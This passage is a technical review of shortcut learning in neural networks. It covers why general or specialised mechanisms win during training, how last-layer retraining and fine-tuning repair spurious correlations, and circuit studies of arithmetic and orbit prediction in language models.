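In-context learning, a model's ability to work out a task from examples in its input without any change to its weights, provides a case that does involve a shortcut. In in-context linear regression, each sequence has a hidden list of numbers $t$, which is the task. The model sees inputs $x$ with outputs $y = t \cdot x$ plus some noise, and has to predict the next output. If $t$ is a single number, there are two ways to estimate it:

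$$\hat t_{\text{general}} = \frac{\sum x_i y_i}{\sum x_i^2 + \sigma^2}, \qquad \hat t_{\text{special}} = \frac{\sum_m t_m\, e^{-E_m/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_m e^{-E_m/2\sigma^2}}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, $t_1, t_2, \dots$ are the tasks used in training, and $E_m$ is the total squared error of task $t_m$ on the examples so far. The general method, ridge regression, works for any task. The specialised method averages the training tasks, giving the most weight to those that best fit the examples.

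Suppose the only training tasks are 1 and −1, $\sigma^2$ is 0.125, and the model has seen $x = 1$ with $y = 0.6$. The general estimate is 0.53 and the specialised one is 1.00. The specialised estimate is almost certainly right if the sequence comes from a training task, but wrong if it comes from a new task with $t = 0.6$. More examples won't correct the error, because 1 will still be the closest training task. A new task is therefore a diagnostic input, and the specialised method is a shortcut.

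*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with two-layer transformers trained on this problem, with eight numbers per task. The number of training tasks ranged from 1 to 32,768, and one further network got a new task every time. Networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended up close to the specialised method, while those trained on 362 or more ended up close to the general one.

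Networks trained on 16 to 128 tasks first moved toward the general method and then away from it. Their error on new tasks fell and later rose, while their predictions on the training tasks kept improving. Hoogland and colleagues had seen a similar sequence in a smaller regression transformer, which first learned a robust form of in-context learning and then specialised to its training distribution.

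The specialised method's lower training loss accounts for its eventual win, but not for why the general method comes first. Carroll and colleagues explain the order with the free-energy formula, which can favour a simple solution with slightly higher loss at first, then favour the lower-loss solution as data accumulate. They expected the specialised solution's $\lambda$ to rise with the number of tasks and its advantage in loss to shrink, which would delay the switch to it.

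Their measurements mostly fit. The difference in loss between the two methods shrank as the number of tasks grew. The estimated $\lambda$ of the specialised networks rose, passing that of the general networks at about the point where the general solution began to appear temporarily. Unexpectedly, the specialised networks' $\lambda$ stopped rising beyond 32 tasks, so they may have learned the specialised method only approximately.

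The formula also predicts that networks will eventually adopt the specialised solution for any finite number of tasks, but those trained on 362 or more tasks kept the general one throughout training. Carroll and colleagues couldn't determine whether the networks lacked capacity, needed more training or had become less able to change, or whether gradient descent doesn't follow the Bayesian theory here.

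### When the general solution would have been enough

In another case, the general solution fades even though it answers every training question correctly. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained a transformer on sequences of eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by an image to classify. Three of the eight showed the same character as the last image, so the network could copy their label. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise it instead. To see which method a network used, the researchers replaced the labels with 0 and 1, assigned at random in each sequence, so that only copying would work.

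Accuracy on the test rose early in training and then fell, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study used the same settings but stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak. Making the network deeper had no consistent effect. Training on more characters slowed the decline, and a moderately uneven mix of common and rare characters delayed it, but neither change prevented it.

Unless it was too strong, weight decay did prevent it, at least for as long as the researchers trained. They infer that copying needs a smaller weight norm than memorising. Applying the decay only to the fully connected layers or the image encoder also helped, but applying it only to the attention layers didn't. This fits earlier evidence that transformers store memorised information in their fully connected layers. Varma and colleagues suggest that the efficiency explanation for grokking applies here too.

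In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied what replaces copying in a transformer with two attention layers. Each sequence had just two labelled images, followed by one for the network to label. The eventual mechanism used a memorised link between the image and its label, but it worked only if that label appeared somewhere in the sequence. When the researchers swapped the two labels, the fully trained network still gave the label it had learned in training.

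Both mechanisms used the second attention layer in nearly the same way. When the researchers put the final second-layer weights into earlier versions of the network from after the initial learning phase, its behaviour hardly changed. The switch between mechanisms happened in the first layer, which stopped attending to the previous item in the sequence and started attending to the current one.

Copying seems to appear only because it shares a layer with the memory-based mechanism. A new network learned very slowly on data that only copying could solve, but it learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer from a network that had finished ordinary training. If a network had fully learned the memory-based mechanism, though, copying didn't appear later, even on data where it would have worked. So one mechanism can help another form early in training but prevent it from forming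 later.

Copying loses even though it gives the right answers. The researchers suspect this is because it has to match two different drawings of the same character, which attention never does perfectly. With cross-entropy, even a small remaining difference in loss keeps changing the weights. A simplified model of the competition predicted that without this disadvantage, copying would win permanently because it forms faster. When the researchers tested this by making one labelled image identical to the last image, copying persisted in both the small network and a 12-layer one.

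### The number of tasks and the length of training

*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) studies the same competition with sequences from Markov chains. A Markov chain moves randomly between states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A model can predict the next state by counting what followed the current state earlier in the sequence, which works for any chain. Or it can identify which training chain produced the sequence and use that chain's memorised probabilities. Each method also has a cruder version that uses only how often each state appears.

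The trained networks used memorised probabilities when there were few chains and counted when there were many. With an intermediate number of chains, they moved from memorised probabilities to counting and then slowly back. The researchers described each network as a weighted mixture of the four methods, with weights fitted only on the training chains. That mixture also predicted how well the network performed on new chains at each stage of training.

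Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned this into a formula. After $N$ training steps on $D$ tasks, the log-odds in favour of the memorised solution are

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

where $\Delta L$ is the memorised solution's advantage in loss and $\Delta K(D)^\beta$ is the penalty for its extra complexity. To estimate complexity, the researchers compressed the code and data each solution needs. They fitted $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the networks' predictions. Setting $\eta$ to zero gives the time when the memorised solution takes over:

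$$N^* = \left[\frac{\Delta K(D)^{\beta}}{\gamma\,\Delta L(D)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the complexity penalty would make the change take four times as long, and so would halving the advantage in loss. If that advantage reached zero, the change would never happen. Adding tasks increases the penalty and reduces the advantage, so $N^*$ grows faster than the number of tasks.

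The formula, with only three fitted numbers, very closely matched the predictions of networks trained on Markov-like sequences, linear regression and classification, including in conditions left out of the fit. This is strong evidence for a trade-off between loss and complexity. But the formula describes the networks' predictions, not the circuits that produce them, and the researchers chose settings in which two solutions explain almost all the behaviour.

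The effect of width is less clear. Park and colleagues found that a network four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before it learned the general solution, and Wurgaft and colleagues also found more memorising in wider networks. But in the 2023 experiments on handwritten characters, wider networks lost in-context learning more slowly.

### Two boundaries

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, published in April, examined the circuits behind these changes in two-layer transformers trained on Markov chains. All the networks began by counting how often each state appeared. What they learned next depended on the number of chains:

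| Training chains | Learned next | After long training |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Memorised probabilities | Memorised probabilities |
| About 94 to 7,000 | General counting of pairs | Memorised probabilities |
| More than about 7,000 | General counting of pairs | General counting of pairs |

The lower boundary depends on whether the network learns the general circuit before it memorises the chains. Memorising takes longer when there are more chains, while learning the general circuit takes about the same time however many there are. Slowing the learning of the general circuit, without changing what the network could compute, roughly doubled the boundary. Speeding up memorising by giving the network each chain's identity raised the boundary about tenfold. With 94 chains, networks from some random starts learned the general circuit early, while others hadn't learned it after 50,000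 steps. These results support the second view, but the order of learning determines only whether the general solution appears, because networks on both sides of this boundary end up memorising.

The upper boundary seems to come from limited capacity. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, the limit depended mainly on the size of the internal summary that identifies the chain and on the layers that turn this summary into probabilities. Removing one of those layers cut the limit by a factor of ten.

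Limited capacity could also explain why Carroll and colleagues' networks stopped leaving the general solution. But Gibson and colleagues inferred the 7,000 figure from how quickly the time needed to memorise was growing, and a second method gave about 5,000. At such numbers, Wurgaft and colleagues' formula predicts extremely slow change rather than no change, and it may not be feasible to train networks long enough to tell the difference.

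### When both mechanisms already fit the data

If two mechanisms have exactly zero loss and there is no weight decay, the gradient is zero and further training changes nothing. With cross-entropy, the loss never reaches zero, so small differences between the mechanisms can still matter. Memory replaced copying when copying matched the images slightly less well, but copying persisted when the match was exact. Longer training therefore doesn't favour a mechanism because it is robust.

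Weight decay keeps changing the weights when the loss is nearly zero, but it favours whichever mechanism needs the smaller weight norm, which may not be the robust one. In grokking, the general rule needs the smaller norm if there are enough data, because memorising each new example requires a larger norm. But a network that uses colour to tell squares from triangles doesn't need a larger norm when more red squares and blue triangles are added to the training data.

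Weight decay can even help the shortcut. In the earlier linear example, where the colour input is ten times as large as the shape input, a network that had learned shape first took about 240 units of further training to switch to colour. With weight decay of strength $\alpha$, the shape weight's head start shrinks as

$$w_s - \frac{w_c}{10} = 5e^{-\alpha t}$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.01, the switch takes only about 34 units.

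Weight decay can also keep a deeper network relying on the mechanism it learned first. Suppose each circuit in Varma and colleagues' simplified model has three layers, so that its squared norm, which weight decay penalises, grows as the output to the power 2/3. Adding a little output then increases the squared norm more in a new circuit than in an established one. If memorising requires four times the squared norm of the general rule for the same output, shifting output to the general rule raises the total squared norm until that rule supplies about 1.5% of the output, and lowers it after that. If memorising requires only 1.2 times as much, the general rule has to supply about 37% before weight decay starts to favour the shift.

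## Is the robust mechanism missing or present but unused?

A network that labels red triangles by their colour may never have learned to recognise shape, or it may encode shape internally without using it to choose the label. If it already encodes shape, a small change to the trained network may be enough to fix the problem. Otherwise, training has to change.

Most classifiers end with a layer that multiplies internal values by weights and adds up the results:

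$$f(x) = \sum_i w_i\, z_i(x)$$

Here $z_i(x)$ is a value that the earlier layers compute from the input $x$. Suppose $z_1$ follows colour and $z_2$ follows shape. With final-layer weights of 1 and 0, the network ignores shape, and changing them to 0 and 1 makes it label by shape. If both values follow colour, no choice of final weights would make it label by shape. Mixed values are harder to judge. If $z_1$ is colour plus half of shape, the last layer can recover shape only by using another value to subtract the colour.

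### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tried this repair in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained a network in the ordinary way, then kept the earlier layers fixed and replaced the last layer with a new one fitted on a small dataset in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. For Waterbirds, this dataset had equal numbers of each type of bird on each background. They fitted the new layer ten times on different balanced samples, using a penalty that sets many weights to zero, and averaged the weights.

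| Task | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages weight each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut usually helps, so some loss there is expected.

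They also trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird, and it got only 38.4% of the worst group right. When they put the same birds on a plain grey background, it got 94% right, almost as many as a network trained on grey backgrounds from the start. The network could recognise the birds, but it usually followed the background when the two conflicted.

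However, this network had already trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) fitted a new last layer to an ImageNet network that had never trained on Waterbirds, and it reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst group. Training the whole network on Waterbirds first raised this only to 92.9%. Networks that started from random weights did poorly on Waterbirds, although on CelebA random starting weights reduced accuracy much less. So the Waterbirds result shows that training with a shortcut can leave existing bird features intact, but it is weak evidence that such training creates them.

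Izmailov and colleagues also examined group DRO, which trains the whole network to reduce the loss on its worst group. On Waterbirds it reached 90.6%, against 68.8% for ordinary training. After both networks were given new last layers, the scores were 90% and 91.1%. Most of group DRO's advantage therefore came from weighting the features better rather than learning better ones.

### How a network can ignore what it encodes

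These results are compatible with those of Shah and colleagues, whose networks gave the same outputs when the neglected feature was shuffled. Shuffling shows only whether a feature affects the output, and a network can encode a feature without using it.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested both properties on the same kind of stacked images. The top half showed a zero or a one, and the bottom half showed another digit, an item of clothing, or a vehicle. When the top digit always predicted the label, the networks misclassified every mismatched image in the worst group. A linear classifier fitted to their internal values could still identify the bottom digit or the clothing accurately, but not the vehicle. When the top digit predicted the label only 95% or 99% of the time, the classifier could identify the vehicle almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone.

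Shah and colleagues' images also paired digits with vehicles, and their shortcut had no exceptions. That is the combination where decoding failed, so the robust feature may have been missing from their networks, at least from the last layer. The second view predicts this for a perfect shortcut. A few exceptions can be enough for a network to learn the feature without relying on it.

Later layers can discard what earlier ones computed, so a network may contain a feature even if it can't be found in the last layer. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) reports that earlier layers are often far more useful than the last one for classifying unfamiliar data.

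### When the repair falls short

Retraining the last layer takes little computation, but someone still has to supply data that break the shortcut. Earlier work had suggested, however, that retraining helps even when the new data are as unbalanced as the original training set. The measurements in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) didn't support the paper's initial hypothesis that this benefit comes from gradient descent's preference for large margins. Even after ten times the usual number of steps, the new layer hadn't reached the max-margin solution, and a group's smallest margin was a poor predictor of its accuracy.

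They then varied the ratio of exceptions to ordinary examples in both datasets. Retraining generally improved worst-group accuracy only when the new data were better balanced than the original data, and lowered it when they were less balanced. Some methods that seem to need no shortcut labels balance the data indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples the original network gets wrong.

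Last-layer retraining can also look more effective than it is. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested it on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases had a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant cases did. For testing, the researchers pasted patches onto some of the malignant images.

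| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The worst group improved by 21 points, but benign cases without a patch became harder to classify. The patch also seems to matter more after the repair than before, at least for malignant images. This may be because the new layer learned to distinguish pasted patches from real ones, although the researchers didn't test this. They found that the new layer kept some neurons that responded to the lesion when it appeared alone but switched to the patch when there was one.

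Texture is another hard case. When an object's shape and texture conflict, a standard ImageNet network classifies it by shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34% by retraining the last layer on images without the usual textures. Training the whole network on those images gives 81.4%, so the earlier layers account for much of the preference for texture.

### Looking for the shortcut inside the network

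If particular neurons carried the shortcut, researchers could simply remove them. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, scored each neuron by how much of the image region it responds to lies inside the shortcut:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{|B_{ij} \cap M_j|}{|B_{ij}|}$$

Here $B_{ij}$ is the region of image $j$ that most activates neuron $i$, $M_j$ is the region the shortcut covers, and $N$ is the number of images. A score of 1 means the neuron responds only to the shortcut.

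In a ResNet-18 trained on the skin images, neuron scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. Switching off the neurons that scored above 0.7 raised worst-group accuracy only from 37% to 40%. Retraining the last layer raised it to 71%, but the average score of the neurons in use fell only from 0.40 to 0.39. The new layer was therefore combining neurons differently rather than avoiding the ones that respond to patches. A method that removes connections throughout the network reached a similar accuracy, 73%, and lowered the average score to 0.18.

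When the researchers removed the connections that seemed to encode patches, accuracy on malignant images without a patch fell from 57% to about 49%, so the same connections also helped to recognise cancer. In vision transformers they found no clear set of neurons devoted to the shortcut, although retraining the last layer still helped. The scores depend on heatmaps, which show only roughly what a neuron responds to.

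In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) measured how much different layers contribute to the error a shortcut causes by training some layers on data with the shortcut and others on clean data. In one test, they added a prominent handwritten digit to the corner of small photographs, and the digit almost always matched the label. A ResNet-18 trained on these images got 25.3% of clean images wrong, compared with 4.3% for one trained on clean images. Training only the last layer on clean images removed about 76% of the extra error. Across four architectures and three datasets, the figure was between 67% and 88% when the shortcut had few exceptions.

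The reverse arrangement worked even better. When the earlier layers learned from clean images and only the last layer learned from images with the shortcut, the extra error almost disappeared, except on CelebA, where up to 17.5% of it remained. The shortcut therefore depends on both the earlier layers, which supply the feature, and the last layer, which relies on it, so changing either can remove most of the error. These networks started from ImageNet weights, which probably makes the last layer easier to repair.

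### Evidence that a feature is used

A probe can find information that the network doesn't use, because later layers may merge groups of inputs that an earlier layer separated cleanly (*The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, 2026). A small set of neurons can also be predictive without being where the computation happens. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) recommends testing separately whether neurons are predictive and whether the computation happens in them, because when many neurons are correlated, different small sets can predict equally well.

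Changing the network's internal values usually gives better evidence, but it can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that searching for the best direction along which to copy values can make a network appear to use a feature when it doesn't. The search can combine a direction that encodes the feature with another that controls the output.

For example, suppose a network's internal state is $(s, o)$, where $s$ is 1 for squares and −1 for triangles, and $o$ is 0.5 for red and −0.5 for blue. No later layer uses $s$, and the network outputs label A when $o$ is positive and B when it is negative. A red square is $(1, 0.5)$ and a red triangle is $(-1, 0.5)$, so the network labels both A. Copying the red triangle's component along the direction $(1, 1)$ into the red square's state changes that state to $(0, -0.5)$ and the label to B. This suggests that the network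 uses shape, even though it gives both shapes the same label without the intervention.

Sutter and colleagues found such false features in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. In studies of shortcuts, researchers can check for them with diagnostic inputs. If changing the shape in the input never changes the answer, the network isn't using shape to answer those inputs, even if an intervention on its internal values suggests it is.

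### Moving from one mechanism to another

If the last layer can't be repaired, an alternative is fine-tuning, which here means continuing to train the whole network on data without the shortcut. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) found in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* that this often leaves the shortcut in place, and they relate the failure to the paths between solutions in weight space.

Two trained networks with weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are mode connected if a path $\gamma$ leads from one to the other without a rise in the loss. Formally, for every $t$ from 0 to 1,

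$$L(\gamma(t)) \le (1-t)\,L(\theta_1) + t\,L(\theta_2)$$

The simplest path is a straight line, $\gamma(t) = (1-t)\theta_1 + t\theta_2$, which blends the two sets of weights.

A small network shows why a straight line can fail where a curve succeeds. Suppose colour and shape are both ±1 and always agree in training, and the network multiplies each input by two weights in turn. One solution has colour weights of 2 and 2 and shape weights of 0, and the other has the reverse. Both give a margin of 4 and a loss of 0.018. Halfway along the straight line all four weights are 1, the margin is only 2, and the loss is 0.127. But if both colour weights are $2\cos\theta$ and both shape weights are $2\sin\theta$, the margin is

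$$4\cos^2\theta + 4\sin^2\theta = 4$$

all the way from one solution to the other. The training loss never changes along this curve, yet the label of a red triangle switches halfway.

Lubana and colleagues found the same pattern in image classifiers. They added a small box to photographs, with its position indicating the label, and compared networks that relied on the box with networks trained without it. Loss stayed low along simple curves between the two types but not along straight lines, even after the researchers reordered equivalent neurons to match. They conjecture that two networks with no low-loss straight line between them must have different mechanisms, and they prove this for a simplified network with one hidden layer. Different mechanisms don't always rule out such a line, since blending a linear classifier that uses colour with one that uses shape needn't raise the loss.

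After fine-tuning on photographs without boxes at a small or medium learning rate, the network usually still relied on the box, and loss stayed low along the straight line between its weights and those of the original network. A large learning rate could change the mechanism, but it is also likely to damage useful features. Fine-tuning also changed the mechanism when the box had always predicted the label, because the original network had learned nothing else it could apply to the new images.

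Their alternative, connectivity-based fine-tuning, adds two terms to the loss on clean images. The first pushes the new weights away from the old mechanism by raising the loss on images with boxes for networks along the straight line between the new and original weights. The second brings each class's average internal values on images with boxes closer to those on images without, so that the new mechanism ignores the box. The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning with 2,500 clean images from ten classes, for networks originally trained on images of which 80% had a box.

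| Method | No box | Matching box | Random box | Matching box, random image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, medium rate | 71.3% | 97.7% | 37.6% | 63.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 65.1% | 81.8% | 27.0% | 53.2% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 70.0% | 70.0% | 69.5% | 9.7% |

With the connectivity-based method, the box barely affects accuracy, and a box on an unrelated image gives roughly the 10% accuracy expected from guessing. The method works less well with 100 classes, where a matching box still raises accuracy from 34.6% to 69.3%.

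Last-layer retraining probably failed here because the clean images contained no boxes, so retraining on them did not penalise the new layer for responding to a box. In Kirichenko and colleagues' balanced data, the shortcut appeared with every label. The connectivity-based method had an advantage over the other two because its additional terms use the original images with boxes.

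## Do large language models show the same preference?

Most of the networks discussed so far were small, and researchers could describe the competing solutions to their tasks in advance. A large language model learns many tasks at once by predicting text, and nobody lists the ways it could do each one. The fine-tuned language models that track reshuffles are an exception, since both of their algorithms are known. For most other abilities, researchers must find the mechanism a model uses before they can ask why training favoured it.

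### Arithmetic from many narrow rules

Arithmetic is a useful test because it has known methods that work for numbers of any size. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues examined how four models (Pythia, GPT-J and two sizes of Llama 3) answer problems such as 226 − 68. In the smaller Llama model, attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the later fully connected layers produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of those layers, or 1.5%, are enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic performance.

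Most of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One becomes active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to even numbers, particular remainders or certain digits. An automated procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to such a pattern. Nikankin and colleagues call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

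Several imprecise rules can together produce an exact answer. The range from 150 to 180 contains 31 numbers, of which 16 are even. A rule favouring numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 narrows these to 158, 168 and 178, and a second range rule, from 140 to 165, leaves only 158. In the model, the rules add to the candidates' scores instead of eliminating them, so no single rule has to be reliable. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less.

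Small networks trained on modular addition eventually replace memorised answers with a general rule, a change known as grokking. Nikankin and colleagues found no such change in versions of Pythia saved between 23,000 and 143,000 training steps. The final set of neurons formed gradually, and at every stage, switching off the 25 neurons per layer that best matched a problem reduced accuracy almost to zero. The comparison with grokking is loose because the small networks saw the same few thousand sums repeatedly, while arithmetic is a small part of Pythia's training text.

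The study also doesn't show that training favored a shortcut over a better method. These models read a number such as 226 as a single unit, while the column method taught in schools requires separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

### Separate rules or parts of one algorithm?

A neuron that responds to a particular remainder could be part of a more general calculation, even if it looks like a narrow rule on its own. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) proposes one such calculation, in which three models, including GPT-J, represent each number as a point on a helix and use the Clock algorithm to turn the helices for $a$ and $b$ into one for $a+b$. Nikankin and colleagues had argued that periodic features like these are only part of the mechanism.

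Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B uses the same addition mechanism for several kinds of question. When asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of its internal state from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem, the model gave the expected sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct.

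Most of the addition takes place in 28 neurons, about 0.2% of one layer. Groups of these neurons calculate the sum's position in cycles of different lengths, such as 2, 5 and 10. The model uses the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Each neuron resembles one of the narrow rules in the earlier study, but together they carry out a fairly general procedure. Listing what single neurons respond to can therefore make a mechanism look more fragmented than it is.

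The weak point is the conversion back to months. Within a single cycle, the model answered 82% of questions about months correctly, and most of its errors came when the answer had to pass December. In 63% of the cases it got wrong, copying its state into an addition problem still revealed the correct sum, such as 30 for the month twenty months after October. A model can therefore use a general method for the first step and still give a wrong answer.

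Feucht and colleagues found the relevant part of the internal state by searching for directions that change the answer, a method that Sutter and colleagues showed can produce false features. False features are less likely here because Feucht and colleagues identified the cycles using only addition problems, and altering the same features during questions about months, weekdays and hours changed the answers as predicted. However, they had to amplify the features tenfold, so other parts of the state probably matter too.

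Changing the wording doesn't seem to require a different mechanism either. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. A small set of neurons mattered in all three formats. When the 8B model solved a calculation in one format but failed in another, copying these neurons' values from the successful run corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the failures come from different activity in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. But the successful run had already worked out the same answer, so the copied values may have carried it over.

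### An approximate carry

Some newer models do read and write one digit at a time, so researchers can see how they handle carrying. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer from left to right, so it needs the carry into each digit before it has written the digits to the right.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity and rounds it down. If $r_1$ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, $r_2$ the sum two columns to the right, and so on, the quantity is

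$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots$$

and the correct carry is its whole-number part. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the columns to the right add up to 14 and 11. That gives $\Phi = 1.51$ and a carry of 1. For 165 + 172 + 161 they add up to 19 and 8, so $\Phi = 1.98$. The carry is still 1, but a slight overestimate would make it 2 and change the answer from 498 to 598.

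If the estimate contains random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability of a wrong carry is approximately

$$Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\delta$ is the fractional part of $\Phi$ and $Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. The model's errors clustered near whole numbers, as this predicts, and the best fit gave $\sigma \approx 0.05$. At that level of noise, the carry is almost never wrong at 1.51, but it is wrong about 2% of the time at 1.90 and 34% of the time at 1.98.

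This resembles a shortcut, since it works for most sums and fails on a recognisable kind of input. But an exact method would fit the training data better, because ordinary sums sometimes fall near a boundary, where this method makes more errors. The model didn't learn the exact method, perhaps because a long chain of carries is hard to compute before writing the first digit.

When the model writes the wrong digit, its activations often still encode the correct one. Wen and colleagues trained one probe to read the sum of the current column and another to read $\Phi$, then replaced digits that were inconsistent with both. This raised per-digit accuracy from 86.3% to 89.6%. Supplying the true carry raised it to 96.0%, which suggests that the carry is the main source of error.

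### Do the findings hold in newer models?

In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma4-12B, the most recent model in these circuit studies, on addition and subtraction with results up to 99. The problems appeared as text or as images. For each combination of operation and format, the researchers found a 22-dimensional part of the model's internal state that largely determined the answer.

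The parts for text and images lay in different directions. Using the text part on image problems, or the image part on text problems, gave only 53.2% of the effect of the matching part. After the researchers rotated and rescaled the swapped part, the figure rose to 91.4%. The numbers are therefore arranged in much the same way for both, so comparing raw directions would again exaggerate the difference between mechanisms.

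The model also forms the whole number before writing its first digit. Thirteen of the 22 dimensions have no direct effect on which digit comes next. Suppose the answer is 52 and the researchers replace the values in those dimensions with those from a problem whose answer is 57. The model still writes 5, but then tends to write 7. Across such pairs, the second digit matched that of the substituted answer 77.6% of the time. A second model, Ministral-3-14B, behaved similarly.

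The 11 most periodic directions accounted for 23% of the effect in Gemma, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B, so a mechanism found in one model may not explain another. Juan and colleagues used only problems that Gemma answered correctly, so their results don't show where its mechanism fails.

Juan and colleagues disabled the model's written reasoning, and the other arithmetic studies also looked at direct answers. The small transformers in Liu and colleagues' study learned a step-by-step solution when they wrote down each intermediate state. A language model may likewise use a more robust mechanism when it writes out its working than when it answers directly.

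### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a model that predicts sequences well has learned the law behind them. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, each given as a sequence of positions. The model predicted orbits in new systems almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

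To find out what it had learned, they fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The researchers then searched for a formula that matched the model's predictions. In five samples of solar systems they found five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance at all. A simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

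Force is only one quantity, so they also devised a more general test, which they call an inductive bias probe. It fine-tunes a model on many small datasets whose labels depend only on the true state of the system, then looks at how the model labels new inputs. For yes-or-no labels, it measures

$$\Pr\big(\hat y(x) = \hat y(x') \mid \text{same state}\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr\big(\hat y(x) \ne \hat y(x') \mid \text{different states}\big)$$

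where $\hat y(x)$ is the fine-tuned model's label for input $x$. Both are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. In the board game Othello, the state is the position of all the pieces, and different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. The table compares a transformer that had learned to predict Othello moves with one that started from random weights.

| | Random weights | Trained on Othello moves |
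|---|---|---|
| Same board, same label | 0.708 | 0.703 |
| Different boards, different labels | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Accuracy at learning which colour has more pieces | 75.4% | 95.6% |

The first two rows suggest that learning to predict moves did not give the model a tendency to generalise by board, even though 99.9% of its top predictions were legal. The model tended to give the same label to different boards that allowed the same next moves. This resembles a shortcut, because a model needs only the set of legal moves to predict the next move.

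The third row suggests the opposite, since training on moves made it much easier to learn a new task that depends on the board. The scores are also hard to interpret, because the probe measures what fine-tuning uses, which can be less than what the model encodes. In a simpler task from the same study, a walker moves along a line of five positions, and a model predicts its next step. Every step is legal in the three middle positions, but the model has to track the exact position to know when the walker reaches an end. The transformer's top predictions were always legal, so it must have encoded more than the set of legal steps, yet it scored only 0.483 and 0.677.

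The orbits pose a different problem because a network could predict all of them without representing force. The researchers generated them by solving Kepler's equation, which describes motion along an ellipse, and left out the planets' pull on each other, so Kepler's geometric rules would be enough. Those rules would also work in any new solar system of the same kind, so they would be a shortcut only if the goal were to predict something other than orbits.

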